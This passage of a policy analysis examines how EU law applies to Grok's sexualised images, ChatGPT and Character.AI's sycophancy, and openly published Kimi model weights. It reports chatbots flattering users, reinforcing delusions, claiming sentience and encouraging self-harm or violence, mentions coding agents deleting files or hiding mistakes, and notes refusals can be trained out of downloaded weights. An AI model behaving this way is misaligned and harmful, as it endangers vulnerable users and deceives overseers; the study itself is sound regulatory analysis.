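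It might even be able to include the developer. The Commission had initially counted all of Musk's companies as part of the provider, including SpaceX and the tunnel builder The Boring Company. X objected that EU case law requires a link between a company's own activity and the alleged violation. Unlike a tunnel builder in a dispute over verification badges, the developer of Grok has an obvious link to the images that Grok made for X.

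X.AI Holdings challenged the decision in the EU courts on 16 February 2026. It argues, as summarised in EUR-Lex's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), that the Commission never addressed X's designation to it and that the competition-law doctrine does not apply to the DSA. The US government is to join the effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

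If X.AI Holdings wins, the Commission could still order X's European company to limit or remove Grok, but it would lose the more direct way to demand a change in the model. The ownership has probably changed, since SpaceX's stock market filing listed legal risks of more than €460 million linked to Grok. The Commission would therefore have to trace the chain of ownership again for a decision on Grok.

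Even if the Commission won, the DSA would not cover all of xAI's products, so the parent company could supply X with a safer version of Grok and keep using the old one elsewhere.

### The new prohibition in the AI Act

Lawmakers closed part of this gap by banning certain AI systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed before the scandal. The Parliament pressed for the ban, and negotiators agreed on the package on 7 May 2026, only five months after the proposal, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

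The new text in Article 5 of the AI Act covers two kinds of output. One is realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other is child sexual abuse material, even if it is entirely synthetic and shows no real child. A company may not put a system that produces either kind on the EU market in two situations:

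- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose, as with an app that advertises "nudification".
- Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

Grok would fall under the second rule, if either. After January 2026, xAI can hardly call the result unforeseeable, and rewording a prompt is not a significant technical modification. The dispute would be about its safeguards. Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation gives these examples:

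- data cleaning, which removes unwanted material from the training data;
- refusal training;
- safe prompt design and output controls;
- guardrails that check prompts while the system is running;
- content classification and filtering;
- usage restrictions;
- mechanisms to detect abuse;
- notice and action mechanisms, through which people can report an image and have the company act on it.

Only the first two change the model. The recital also states that the ban should not prevent developers from building the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. xAI can therefore keep a model that could generate nude images of a real person if the system around it reliably blocks such requests. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

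A person or company that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if they use it in order to make such material. An advertising agency, for example, does not break it by using an image generator with weak safeguards to make ordinary pictures.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the ban, compared with 6% under the DSA. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, with the AI Office responsible for Grok inside X. The ban does not apply retroactively to the images of January 2026, so the Commission still needs the DSA to penalise X for those.

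### Objections to the speed and breadth of the ban

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new provisions or should have enforced the existing ones vigorously. This is a strong objection for Grok on X, because X already had to assess and reduce these risks, and lawmakers wrote, adopted and applied a new ban while the case about those duties was still open.

It is weaker for the many small nudification sites. They have far fewer than 45 million EU users, so Articles 34 and 35 never applied to them. The ban applies to systems of any size, but it also needs enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began.

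On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. The ban makes it easier to classify such apps as illegal, and the DSA requires the largest services that lead users to them to deal with the risk.

The speed of the process also left companies with some uncertainty. The Commission published only draft guidelines on the ban, on the day the ban began, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. For now, providers must judge for themselves which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". This is hardest for developers who release systems that anyone can download, because they cannot add a filter to copies already on other people's computers. Recital 12 partly allows for this by making corrective measures depend on how the developer released the system.

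A broad ban could also restrict legitimate art, satire or medicine. The regulation acknowledges that it interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but describes the interference as narrow. It excludes cartoons, images of people who can't be identified, images made with consent and certain medical uses. These exclusions answer most of the objection that the ban is too broad, at least for images of adults.

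The ban may be too narrow for the Grok case. Recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A fake picture of a real woman in a bikini would therefore usually be lawful under the ban, although images like this set off the flood of sexualised images on X. The DSA is broader, because its category of gender-based violence does not depend on how much skin an image shows. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, spoke of an "outright ban on AI nudification apps". That describes the rule for apps built to create such images, but general image generators face something closer to a duty to install good safeguards.

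### Whether the rule would work for other dangerous outputs

The ban has an advantage over the two regimes for systemic risk because it requires neither 45 million users nor a model trained with 10^25 operations. It lets a developer keep a useful ability but makes the company responsible if the product produces a foreseeable, harmful output for anyone who asks. An authority can test whether it does by entering prompts and checking the outputs.

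The rule works for sexual images because they are easy to describe and usually easy to recognise. The main thing an examiner cannot tell from the picture is whether the person shown consented. Lawmakers could probably write similar rules for a few other outputs of this kind, such as a clone of a real person's voice made without consent, or complete instructions for producing a specified nerve agent.

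This kind of ban is poorly suited to most help with cyber and biological attacks, because much of that help has legitimate uses or comes in harmless pieces, and there may be no single output to ban. The "reproducible" requirement is another problem. An image generator that produces abuse material once in 10,000 attempts might pass the test, but a chatbot that gives one competent person a workable plan for a pathogen even once could cause a catastrophe. If lawmakers dropped the requirement, almost any capable model might fail the test.

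This kind of ban is least suited to misalignment. When a coding agent deletes files or hides its mistakes, nobody has asked it to, and testers often did not foresee the circumstances. A ban on outputs would therefore give its developer little guidance on what to prevent. Requiring "state-of-the-art" safeguards is also less useful here, because weak measures could count as adequate if no developer has better ones.

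Copying the rule would also require an exemption for testing. Under Recital 13, the ban on systems that generate child abuse material does not prevent legitimate safety tests where national law permits them. Developers and authorities would need similar protection to check whether a chatbot gives out weapon instructions.

The rule could therefore supplement the AI Act's duties on model developers for a short list of recognisable outputs, especially in products from companies too small for those duties to apply. It could not replace an assessment of what a model can do and tends to do.

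### The four questions for Grok on X

1. **Is there a designated service?** Yes for Grok inside X, which the Commission designated in April 2023 and which then had 112 million monthly users in the EU. Grok's separate app and website are not designated.

2. **Is the harm in an Article 34 category?** Yes. The images fall under gender-based violence, the protection of minors and harm to well-being, and many are also illegal content. Dissemination is no obstacle, because Grok published them on a social network.

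3. **Does the risk stem from that service's design, functioning or use in the EU?** Yes for images that people made or shared on X. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and the Commission's case rests on its deployment there. Images that people make and view only on Grok.com do not stem from X.

4. **Can an Article 35 measure change the model, or only what surrounds it?** X can certainly restrict Grok on its platform. An order to retrain the model is possible in principle, but it would be easier to enforce if the EU courts accept that the "provider" of X includes the parent company. The new ban applies to Grok wherever xAI offers it in the EU, though it too lets xAI choose filters over retraining if they work reliably.

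## ChatGPT and Character.AI: chatbot behaviour that harms users' mental health

The Grok images on X hurt people who may never have used a chatbot. A chatbot can also harm its own user, in a private conversation, by agreeing when it should not. If someone writes that strangers are sending them messages through car number plates, a good reply would calmly express doubt, and might suggest talking to a friend or a doctor, rather than praise the person's insight and help decode the plates.

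Researchers call excessive agreement with users "sycophancy". It is a mild form of misalignment, because developers do not intend it. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it, but in 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

After training a model on large amounts of text, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer with several "reward signals", and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model that gets too much of its reward from users' approval learns to agree with them.

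OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, added a reward signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

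OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. User approval misled the company twice, first in training and then in testing. On the Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), and on the Monday it began restoring the previous version.

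A sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a careful person. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically, with a user who weighs evidence perfectly by the rules of probability. The user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns more confident and gets more support. Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth might not stop this, since it could still pick only the true facts that fit the suspicion.

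### What is known about the harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the largest figures. The company estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. According to the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the 0.07% corresponds to about 560,000 people worldwide.

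These numbers measure how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Any very large group includes people in a mental health crisis. Automatic detection of rare conditions also produces many false alarms.

Two studies from 2026 look at what chatbots wrote to people who came to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human reviewers in 77.9% of a sample.

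More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21.2% the chatbots presented themselves as sentient. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They did worse when users expressed thoughts of violence, discouraging those thoughts in only 16.7% of cases. They encouraged them in a third of cases according to the paper's summary, but in 17% according to its main text.

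Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. This is only a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to write such messages.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) then used 589 excerpts from 18 users' conversations to test other models. Most excerpts were about 20 messages long. After each user message, the model under test received the real conversation so far and generated its own reply. A second model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious. The table shows how often two groups of behaviours occurred.

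| Replies | Delusion-linked behaviour | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |

The percentages are high partly because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. The comparison between models is more informative and shows that developers can greatly reduce the problem. But progress is uneven. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones, and extra reasoning made little difference.

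Long conversations made several behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, but its test used requests for self-harm instructions, which a model can refuse without discouraging the user from self-harm.

Neither study can show how often a chatbot makes a healthy person ill, because both rely on a few people who had already come to harm. Other research does not show this either. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis", of which six were conceptual and one used simulated users. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that sycophancy interacts with a person's existing vulnerabilities. That is plausible, and it would mean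 that chatbots more often worsen an illness than cause one. The evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions in conversation is much stronger.

### Why the DSA fits better here

Article 34(1)(d) of the DSA names serious harm to a person's physical and mental well-being and the protection of minors. The European Commission listed both when it announced ChatGPT's designation. Applying the DSA to these risks doesn't require a broad reading of "public security" or a decision on whether a private answer counts as "dissemination".

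The harm is also more closely linked to the service than it is with weapons. A would-be attacker takes ChatGPT's answer and does the damage elsewhere, perhaps with help from other sources, whereas a delusion can grow within the conversation, through replies from OpenAI's model and memory stored by its product. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a user whom ChatGPT encouraged to stop prescribed medication and take more ketamine. OpenAI could hardly argue that such a risk does not stem from the design or functioning of ChatGPT. Its best objection is that many of these conversations involve no web search, so the designation may not cover them.

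The AI Act fits less well, partly because none of the four compulsory risks in its Code of Practice describes sycophancy, though "harmful manipulation" comes closest. The Act's definition of systemic risk is another obstacle if it covers only risks that are significantly greater in the most advanced models. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions far less than GPT-4o did, so this risk would probably fall outside that definition even though it remains serious.

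### What OpenAI would have to measure

OpenAI already tests for some of this. After the 2025 changes, GPT-5's replies in difficult mental health conversations scored as 92% compliant with the desired behaviour in the company's automated tests, up from 27%. However, these tests measure compliance with OpenAI's own standards. It matters who sets those standards, because clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

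An adequate assessment under Article 34 would cover at least the following:

- **Replies in the finished product.** GPT-4o did better in *DelusionEval* than the original chatbots had, possibly because the test left out ChatGPT's memory and system prompt. OpenAI should therefore test the version that people use, with memory switched on and over hundreds of messages.
- **Differences between users.** It should report results separately for minors, for people who show signs of crisis and for the EU's languages. Moore and colleagues excluded conversations that were not in English.
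- **Differences between versions.** When OpenAI compares a new model with the old one, it should include sycophancy.
- **Effects on people.** OpenAI already gives different versions to different groups of users and compares their ratings. It could also check whether one group later shows more signs of distress or dependence.

The last item would provide the causal evidence that published research lacks. It would be wrong to give people a version that OpenAI expects to harm them, but the company could compare its current model with one it expects to be safer.

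Outside researchers could check some of the results. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation brings ChatGPT under Article 40 of the DSA, which lets vetted researchers request data on systemic risks. Until now, researchers have depended on volunteers. Conversations about suicide are among the most private data a company can hold, so access to them would need strict safeguards.

### Retraining the model or changing the interface

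Some Article 35 measures would change the model itself. OpenAI could give user ratings less weight in training, or train the model on replies written by clinicians. It trained on such replies in 2025, and estimates that its changes reduced undesired replies by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of conversation.

OpenAI can also change how ChatGPT behaves without retraining a model, by rewriting the system prompt, returning to an earlier model or sending sensitive conversations to a safer one. It can also change only the interface, for example by adding reminders to take a break, links to crisis helplines, age checks or a limit on conversation length. A length limit would directly address the weakness that DelusionEval found, though it could also cut someone off in the middle of a crisis.

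The Commission has a better case for requiring retraining here than with weapons. A filter can block a recipe for a toxin, but it may miss replies that feed a delusion, because each may look harmless by itself. In April 2025 the new system prompt removed much of the problem, yet OpenAI still withdrew the model. OpenAI has also shown that retraining is feasible, which makes it harder to call requiring it unreasonable or disproportionate.

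An order to retrain ChatGPT could still harm users if it made the chatbot cold or evasive. Moore and colleagues note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help people, and they cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The Commission would do better to require a measurable improvement, such as fewer replies that endorse delusions in long conversations, and let OpenAI decide how to achieve it.

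### Character.AI, below both thresholds

Character.AI offers conversations with fictional characters. Its users spend an average of 80 minutes a day on it, compared with 95 on TikTok, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. A US lawsuit alleges that one of its chatbots played a direct role in the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. For a vulnerable user, this kind of service may well be riskier than ChatGPT, because emotional attachment is part of its appeal.

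Character.AI is too small to be designated under the DSA. The company has not published a conclusive figure for its EU users, but The Decoder reports 20 million monthly users worldwide. Even if all of them lived in the EU, the service would have less than half the required number.

Character.AI is probably an online platform, however. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* explains that users give a character a name, voice, description and greeting, and can then publish it for others to chat with. Lorente and Gardhouse's argument about public custom GPTs therefore applies to these characters too, though not to the model's replies. The argument is more convincing here because shared characters are central to the service.

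Character.AI's models probably fall below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk too. Its own family of models, Kaiju, includes versions with 13 and 34 billion parameters, according to a summary of the company's blog on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 34 billion parameters would need about 49 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, which is a lot for a model of that size. But a model three times as large would need only about 16 trillion, so we can't be certain without the company's training figures. Kaiju's training also used reinforcement learning from user feedback, the method that contributed to OpenAI's problem in 2025.

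Character.AI has been moving towards openly available models from other developers since 2025, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*. The original developer of such a model keeps the duties for it unless Character.AI changes the model very substantially.

Several lesser duties still apply:

- **Basic DSA duties.** Character.AI must provide contact points and let people report illegal content. Inflection AI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* shows how a smaller chatbot, Pi, does this through a feedback form. If a hosting service learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life, it must also tell the authorities.
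- **Protection of minors.** Under Article 28(1) of the DSA, online platforms that minors can access must ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms DSA Guidelines* notes that banning minors in the terms of service does not necessarily remove this duty. Character.AI's terms bar under-16s in the European Economic Area, and in 2025 the company stopped teenagers from talking to its chatbots.
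- **AI Act duties for systems.** The company must make sure users know that they are talking to an AI. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or social situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

These duties give adults little protection. Most replies that feed a delusion are legal, so a form for reporting illegal content does not help. Many people in the chat log study believed the chatbot was conscious even though they knew it was an AI, so telling users that they are talking to an AI also offers little protection. The ban in Article 5 could apply in a severe case, but an authority would have to prove that the system exploited a vulnerability and changed the person's behaviour. Unlike OpenAI, Character.AI is not required to look for such risks across its service each year.

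Even Article 28 may stop applying. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, will buy the app if a court approves. The new owner would take over the duties that come with running the service. But the DSA exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million from most of its rules for online platforms, including Article 28. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18, which reduces the immediate risk to minors, but other minors could still sign up with a false age.

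The problem goes beyond one company. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) places standalone chatbots in a regulatory grey zone. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the EU has no specific framework for AI companions. The European consumer organisation BEUC also finds gaps in EU law in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which is based partly on tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI.

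### Product defect or systemic risk

One could object that this is an ordinary product defect. A medicine with a dangerous side effect harms patients one at a time, and nobody calls that a systemic risk. Delusions likewise do not spread from one ChatGPT account to the next. The documented cases are also few for a service of this size. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases and at least 14 deaths that people have linked to such conversations.

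The usual reply is that these harms are systemic because so many people use the chatbots. If OpenAI's figures for the share of users showing signs of crisis in a given week applied to the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT search each month, about 110,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and about 240,000 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. These estimates are rough, because OpenAI's figures are global and a year old. They also count people at risk, not people harmed. By the same reasoning, any small fault in a popular product would be systemic.

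A better reply is that the harms have a common cause. One change to GPT-4o's training altered how the model treated a very large number of people within two days, and neither they nor their doctors could easily have known why. OpenAI could see a pattern that a doctor treating one patient would miss, which is a good reason to make the provider look for the risk before people get hurt. The wording of Article 34 supports this, because it refers to a person's well-being and does not require harm to pass from one person to another. Product liability and consumer law may still matter for compensation, but they do not replace a yearly risk assessment.

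This reasoning works for ChatGPT, but it also shows a weakness in the DSA's user threshold. A companion app with a few million users can have the same common cause of harm and a higher risk for each user.

### The four questions for ChatGPT and Character.AI

1. **Is there a designated service?** Yes for ChatGPT, although the coverage of conversations without a web search is unsettled. No for Character.AI, which has far too few users.

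2. **Is the harm in an Article 34 category?** Yes. Article 34(1)(d) names serious harm to mental well-being and the protection of minors. The same harm on Character.AI would fit the category, but Article 34 does not apply there.

3. **Does the risk stem from that service's design, functioning or use in the EU?** Yes for ChatGPT, if the conversation is part of the designated service. The model writes the replies, the product stores the history, and the harm develops as the person uses them.

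4. **Can an Article 35 measure change the model, or only what surrounds it?** It can change the model, and the case for retraining is stronger than for weapons because filters miss harm that builds up over many replies. OpenAI has already retrained its model for this purpose. Nobody can require the same of Character.AI under Article 35.

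## Kimi K3.1 Pro and model-sharing sites: dangerous models distributed as files

Character.AI is too small for the DSA's strictest duties, but it still runs a service that it can change. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model themselves, and there may be no service between the model and its user.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its most capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. They are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, but the model is still very good at hacking.

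### What publication changes

When people use Kimi through Moonshot's app, their prompts go to Moonshot's servers, and the company can filter the prompts, close an account or replace the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, where Moonshot cannot see what they do with it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that a developer is then less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Security researchers already run models this way. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of the previous model, Kimi K3, on a copy that the security firm hosted itself.

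A downloaded copy of Kimi lacks the filters that run on Moonshot's servers. It keeps the refusals that Moonshot trained into the model, but users can often remove these with a little further training. Kimi may have few such refusals to begin with. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

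Running the model takes a lot of hardware, however. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time. The files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which is far too much for a single machine with consumer graphics cards, as IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* points out. A novice is unlikely to run it at home, but a criminal group could rent the servers, and other companies can offer the model online with whatever safeguards they choose.

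Moonshot's licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* mentions two conditions, both commercial. Companies with revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement before they sell access to the model, and very large products must display the model's name.

### What Moonshot removed from training

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to the summary of the launch post in Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed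 both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these removals. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with the usual defences switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the unfiltered version succeeded in 90.5% of tasks, the released one in 81% and Kimi K3 in 33.3%.

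So the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the model still solves four out of five. Much of the ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone with the weights could also train the model on hacking material again.

Moonshot says its principle is not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says that closed models public for at least three months are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro, and that open weights help defenders check old software that nobody else reviews. The ExploitBench scores listed by IT之家 support the first claim. On this public test, which is based on flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91 and GPT-6 Astra scored 100.

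These scores don't reflect the safeguards on closed models, which developers can keep improving. UK AISI and CAISI had to switch those safeguards off in the American models to measure what the models could do. A somewhat weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that does, so a model can add to the danger even if others are better at hacking.

### The file as content on a hosting site

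Hugging Face stores files at its users' request and makes them available to the public, so it is a hosting service and an online platform under the DSA. Moonshot supplied the file, so the doubts about whether a chatbot hosts its own answers do not apply.

There is no public sign that the Commission has designated Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub, or Civitai, a site for image-generation models, so Articles 34 and 35 do not apply to them. User numbers are also a poor guide to these sites' importance for safety, because the DSA's threshold counts only people who use the site itself. If one company downloads a model from Hugging Face and offers it to ten million customers, those customers do not count as Hugging Face users.

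The main remaining provision is Article 16, the "notice and action" rule, which applies to hosting services of any size. Anyone can report a specific file to the site. The notice must explain why the file is illegal, give its exact location and normally include the sender's name and email address. The site must decide diligently and objectively, and tell the sender the outcome. If it removes the file, Article 17 requires it to give the uploader its reasons.

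The site is under pressure to act because it can itself become liable. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it loses this protection if it learns of the content and fails to remove it quickly. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Hugging Face does not have to search its collection for dangerous models, because Article 8 rules out general monitoring duties.

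### Whether a lawful model can be illegal content

A dangerous model is illegal content under the DSA only if it breaks EU or national law, and no EU law bans people from possessing a capable general-purpose model. A notice about Kimi K3.1 Pro would need some other legal basis.

A model may be illegal because of what it contains. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain that models are both content and tools. A generative model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them, so one that returns real abuse images or whole copyrighted books may be illegal on this ground. The same argument doesn't cover models that are dangerous because they can be used for hacking.

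Criminal law on hacking tools comes closer to covering dangerous models. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who distribute programs designed or adapted primarily for such attacks, if they intend someone to use them that way. The rule would almost certainly not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it is a general assistant whose developer tried to reduce its hacking skill, but it could cover a version that somebody had retrained and advertised for breaking into networks.

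A third basis is the AI Act. Recital 12 of the DSA gives the sale of non-compliant products as an example of illegal content. By analogy, a model could be illegal content if its developer put it on the EU market without meeting the AI Act's duties. This is the most promising argument against a dangerous general-purpose model, but it would rarely work in an ordinary notice. Hugging Face cannot tell from a complaint whether Moonshot assessed the model's risks properly, and the relevant documents go to the AI Office.

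If the AI Office ordered Moonshot to withdraw the model, the illegality would be clear. Hugging Face would then risk liability if it ignored a notice that cited the order. The DSA could therefore help enforce a decision under the AI Act, even though it offers little basis for making one.

Models built to undress people have been an easier case since the new ban in Article 5 of the AI Act took effect. But the ban applies to AI systems, and a site might argue that a file of weights on its own is a model, not a system.

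Few public discussions on Hugging Face have raised the AI Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the site's public records up to September 2026, including more than a million discussions. Only 73 discussions matched their search terms, and some were false matches. The genuine ones included reports of alleged violations. The study does not show how many formal notices Hugging Face receives, because a notice need not appear in a public discussion.

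### What sites have removed

The best-documented removal, that of the language model "GPT-4chan" from Hugging Face, had little to do with law. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained the model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He let it post there over 30,000 times and then uploaded it to Hugging Face. When one visitor prompted it with harmless tweets, it produced a racial slur and a conspiracy theory about Jews.

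Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the online demo and one-click deployment. The staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool" and that others could use it for research on detecting hate speech.

That objection is stronger for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has far more legitimate uses than GPT-4chan. GitHub has faced the same problem with software for exploiting security flaws, which it allows for research but not in direct support of an attack. A similar rule on model-sharing sites would leave Kimi online.

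Sites have clearer grounds for removing models that generate sexual imagery, but they have not applied their rules consistently. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports models on Hugging Face that violated the site's ban on sexual content made without consent or involving minors. A search for terms such as "undress" and "teen" found more than 29,000 image and video models on Civitai and Hugging Face. These terms do not prove what a model is for, so the number of abusive models may be much lower.

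Removal also has limited effect. It can make a model harder for new users to find, which matters for a small undressing tool aimed at people with no technical skill. But people keep the copies they already have, and a determined attacker can look for another site or model. DeepSeek's downloadable V4.1-Flash, for example, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own hacking test, higher than K3.1 Pro.

Gorwa and Veale concluded that model-sharing sites were in "a sort of regulatory vacuum" between platform law and AI law. The AI Act's duties on developers have since filled part of it, but the description still largely holds for the sites themselves when a model is dangerous but lawful.

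### Open-source exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act places fewer obligations on developers who share their models freely. Under Article 53(2), they need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or instructions for companies that build on the model. Article 54 also exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

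None of these exemptions apply if the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then meet the ordinary duties and the stricter ones in Article 55, as if the model were closed.

Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably not qualify for the exemptions anyway. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission does not accept a licence as open source if it requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Moonshot's licence requires one for larger companies that sell access.

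The model probably also exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations. It uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so by the rule of thumb applied to Character.AI's models, its training would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot has not published the number of training tokens for K3.1 Pro, but it trained Kimi K2, a much smaller model from 2025, on 15.5 trillion. K3.1 Pro's extensive post-training also counts towards the total number of operations.

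Moonshot could contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the best closed models. This would be difficult because Moonshot wrote in its launch post that K3.1 Pro "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" on tests of coding, knowledge and work as an agent. If the argument succeeded, the strict duties would not cover a model whose safeguards anyone with the weights can remove.

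Several of the Article 55 duties achieve less once the weights are public. Protecting the weights from theft becomes pointless, and Moonshot can hardly monitor incidents on computers it cannot see. The AI Office can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93, but a recall will not reach most private copies. The developer's assessment before publication therefore matters far more than it would for a closed model.

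### Who answers for a modified model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to a sharing site is the model's provider, and the site is not. Someone who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original computation is unknown and the model poses a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

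This protects small companies. A firm that adapts Kimi to answer questions about insurance should not have to repeat Moonshot's work on the risks of weapons and cyber attacks.

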